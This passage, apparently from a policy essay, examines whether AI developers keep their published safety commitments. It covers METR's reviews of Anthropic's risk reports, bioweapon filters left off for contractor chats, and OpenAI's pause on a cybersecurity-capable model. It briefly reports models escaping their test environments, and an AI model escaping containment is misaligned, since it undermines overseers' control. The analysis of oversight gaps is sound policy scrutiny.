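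The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions about risk. Gujarat's reformed auditors worked under better conditions because the factories they inspected could not edit their reports.

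Still, the arrangement has produced real criticism more than once. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, METR objected that staff surveys of this kind are hard to interpret. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before being able to do all of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

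SB 53 did not require any of these reviews. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so we can't infer from this case what the same check would find at a developer that refuses.

### Filters that did not run

Anthropic itself disclosed a plainer failure in the August report. In May 2025, it first released models with filters meant to block answers that would help someone build a biological weapon, after deciding that it could no longer rule out that danger. But the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

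For 11 months, Anthropic had the right policy and a working safeguard, but the safeguard didn't cover everyone who used the models. The danger was probably smaller than the number of chats implies, because contractors may be less likely than members of the public to want a weapon. Yet the gap arose where one would expect from Siegmann and Anderljung's theory, in a filter that a company can leave off for one group of users, by choice or by mistake. In the same way, a vendor could unintentionally leave its customers in Ohio without a safeguard.

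No outsider could have found this fault by reading the company's policy or testing its public product. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. He thought somewhat better of the company after reading it, assuming it had not left out the worst.

### Work that developers paused

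There is some evidence that a framework has restrained a company, though it is harder to find. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security in place.

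This is close to the test the theory needs, because keeping to the framework delayed OpenAI's work on a valuable product. But the pause covered only part of the work, and OpenAI released the model in September. The company had also suffered an embarrassing break-in weeks earlier, so it might have tightened security without any framework. The public knows about the pause only from OpenAI.

Astra is also one of the models for which OpenAI published no risk tiers. If both accounts are right, OpenAI did the difficult thing its voluntary policy called for but skipped an easy piece of paperwork in the framework it had written for California, which is the opposite of paper compliance. This may be because OpenAI's engineers work with the Preparedness Framework every day, while the newer document exists mainly for regulators. Compliance staff in the surveys similarly distinguished duties that help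 with their work from duties that produce files for auditors.

OpenAI paused another unreleased model in July after it escaped its test environment, but KQED does not link the pause to any framework or law. Anthropic said in its August report that it did not plan to release a model known as Model 2, but a developer can have many reasons for not releasing a model. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a better example of a safeguard that a company added because of its own policy, despite the gap in their coverage.

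In all these examples, the companies were following their own policies or reacting to an accident. None is a clear case of a developer delaying a release because SB 53 or the EU AI Act required it, and none involves a company extending a European safeguard to other countries.

### How far to trust individual cases

These cases show that a developer can publish a commitment and then fail to carry it out, or carry it out only under an interpretation that favours the company. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the public, as when a company claims an exception that the commitment doesn't mention, applies old test results to a new product, or turns on a safeguard for only some users.

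The cases can't establish how common such gaps are. Suppose five developers each release ten models a year, and 20 written commitments apply to each release. That makes 1,000 chances a year to break a commitment, and five known breaches would be 0.5% of them. If outsiders discover only one breach in 50, the true number would be 250, or 25%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

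The companies that disclose the most may also look the worst. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported models escaping from their tests. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers may have had no such accidents, or may have had some and not disclosed them. California's annual summaries could help a little, but they will leave out names and any incident outside the law's definition.

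Successful compliance is even harder to see. If a tester finds a fault and the company delays the launch by two weeks to fix it, customers in Munich and Ohio get a safer model, but journalists have nothing to report.
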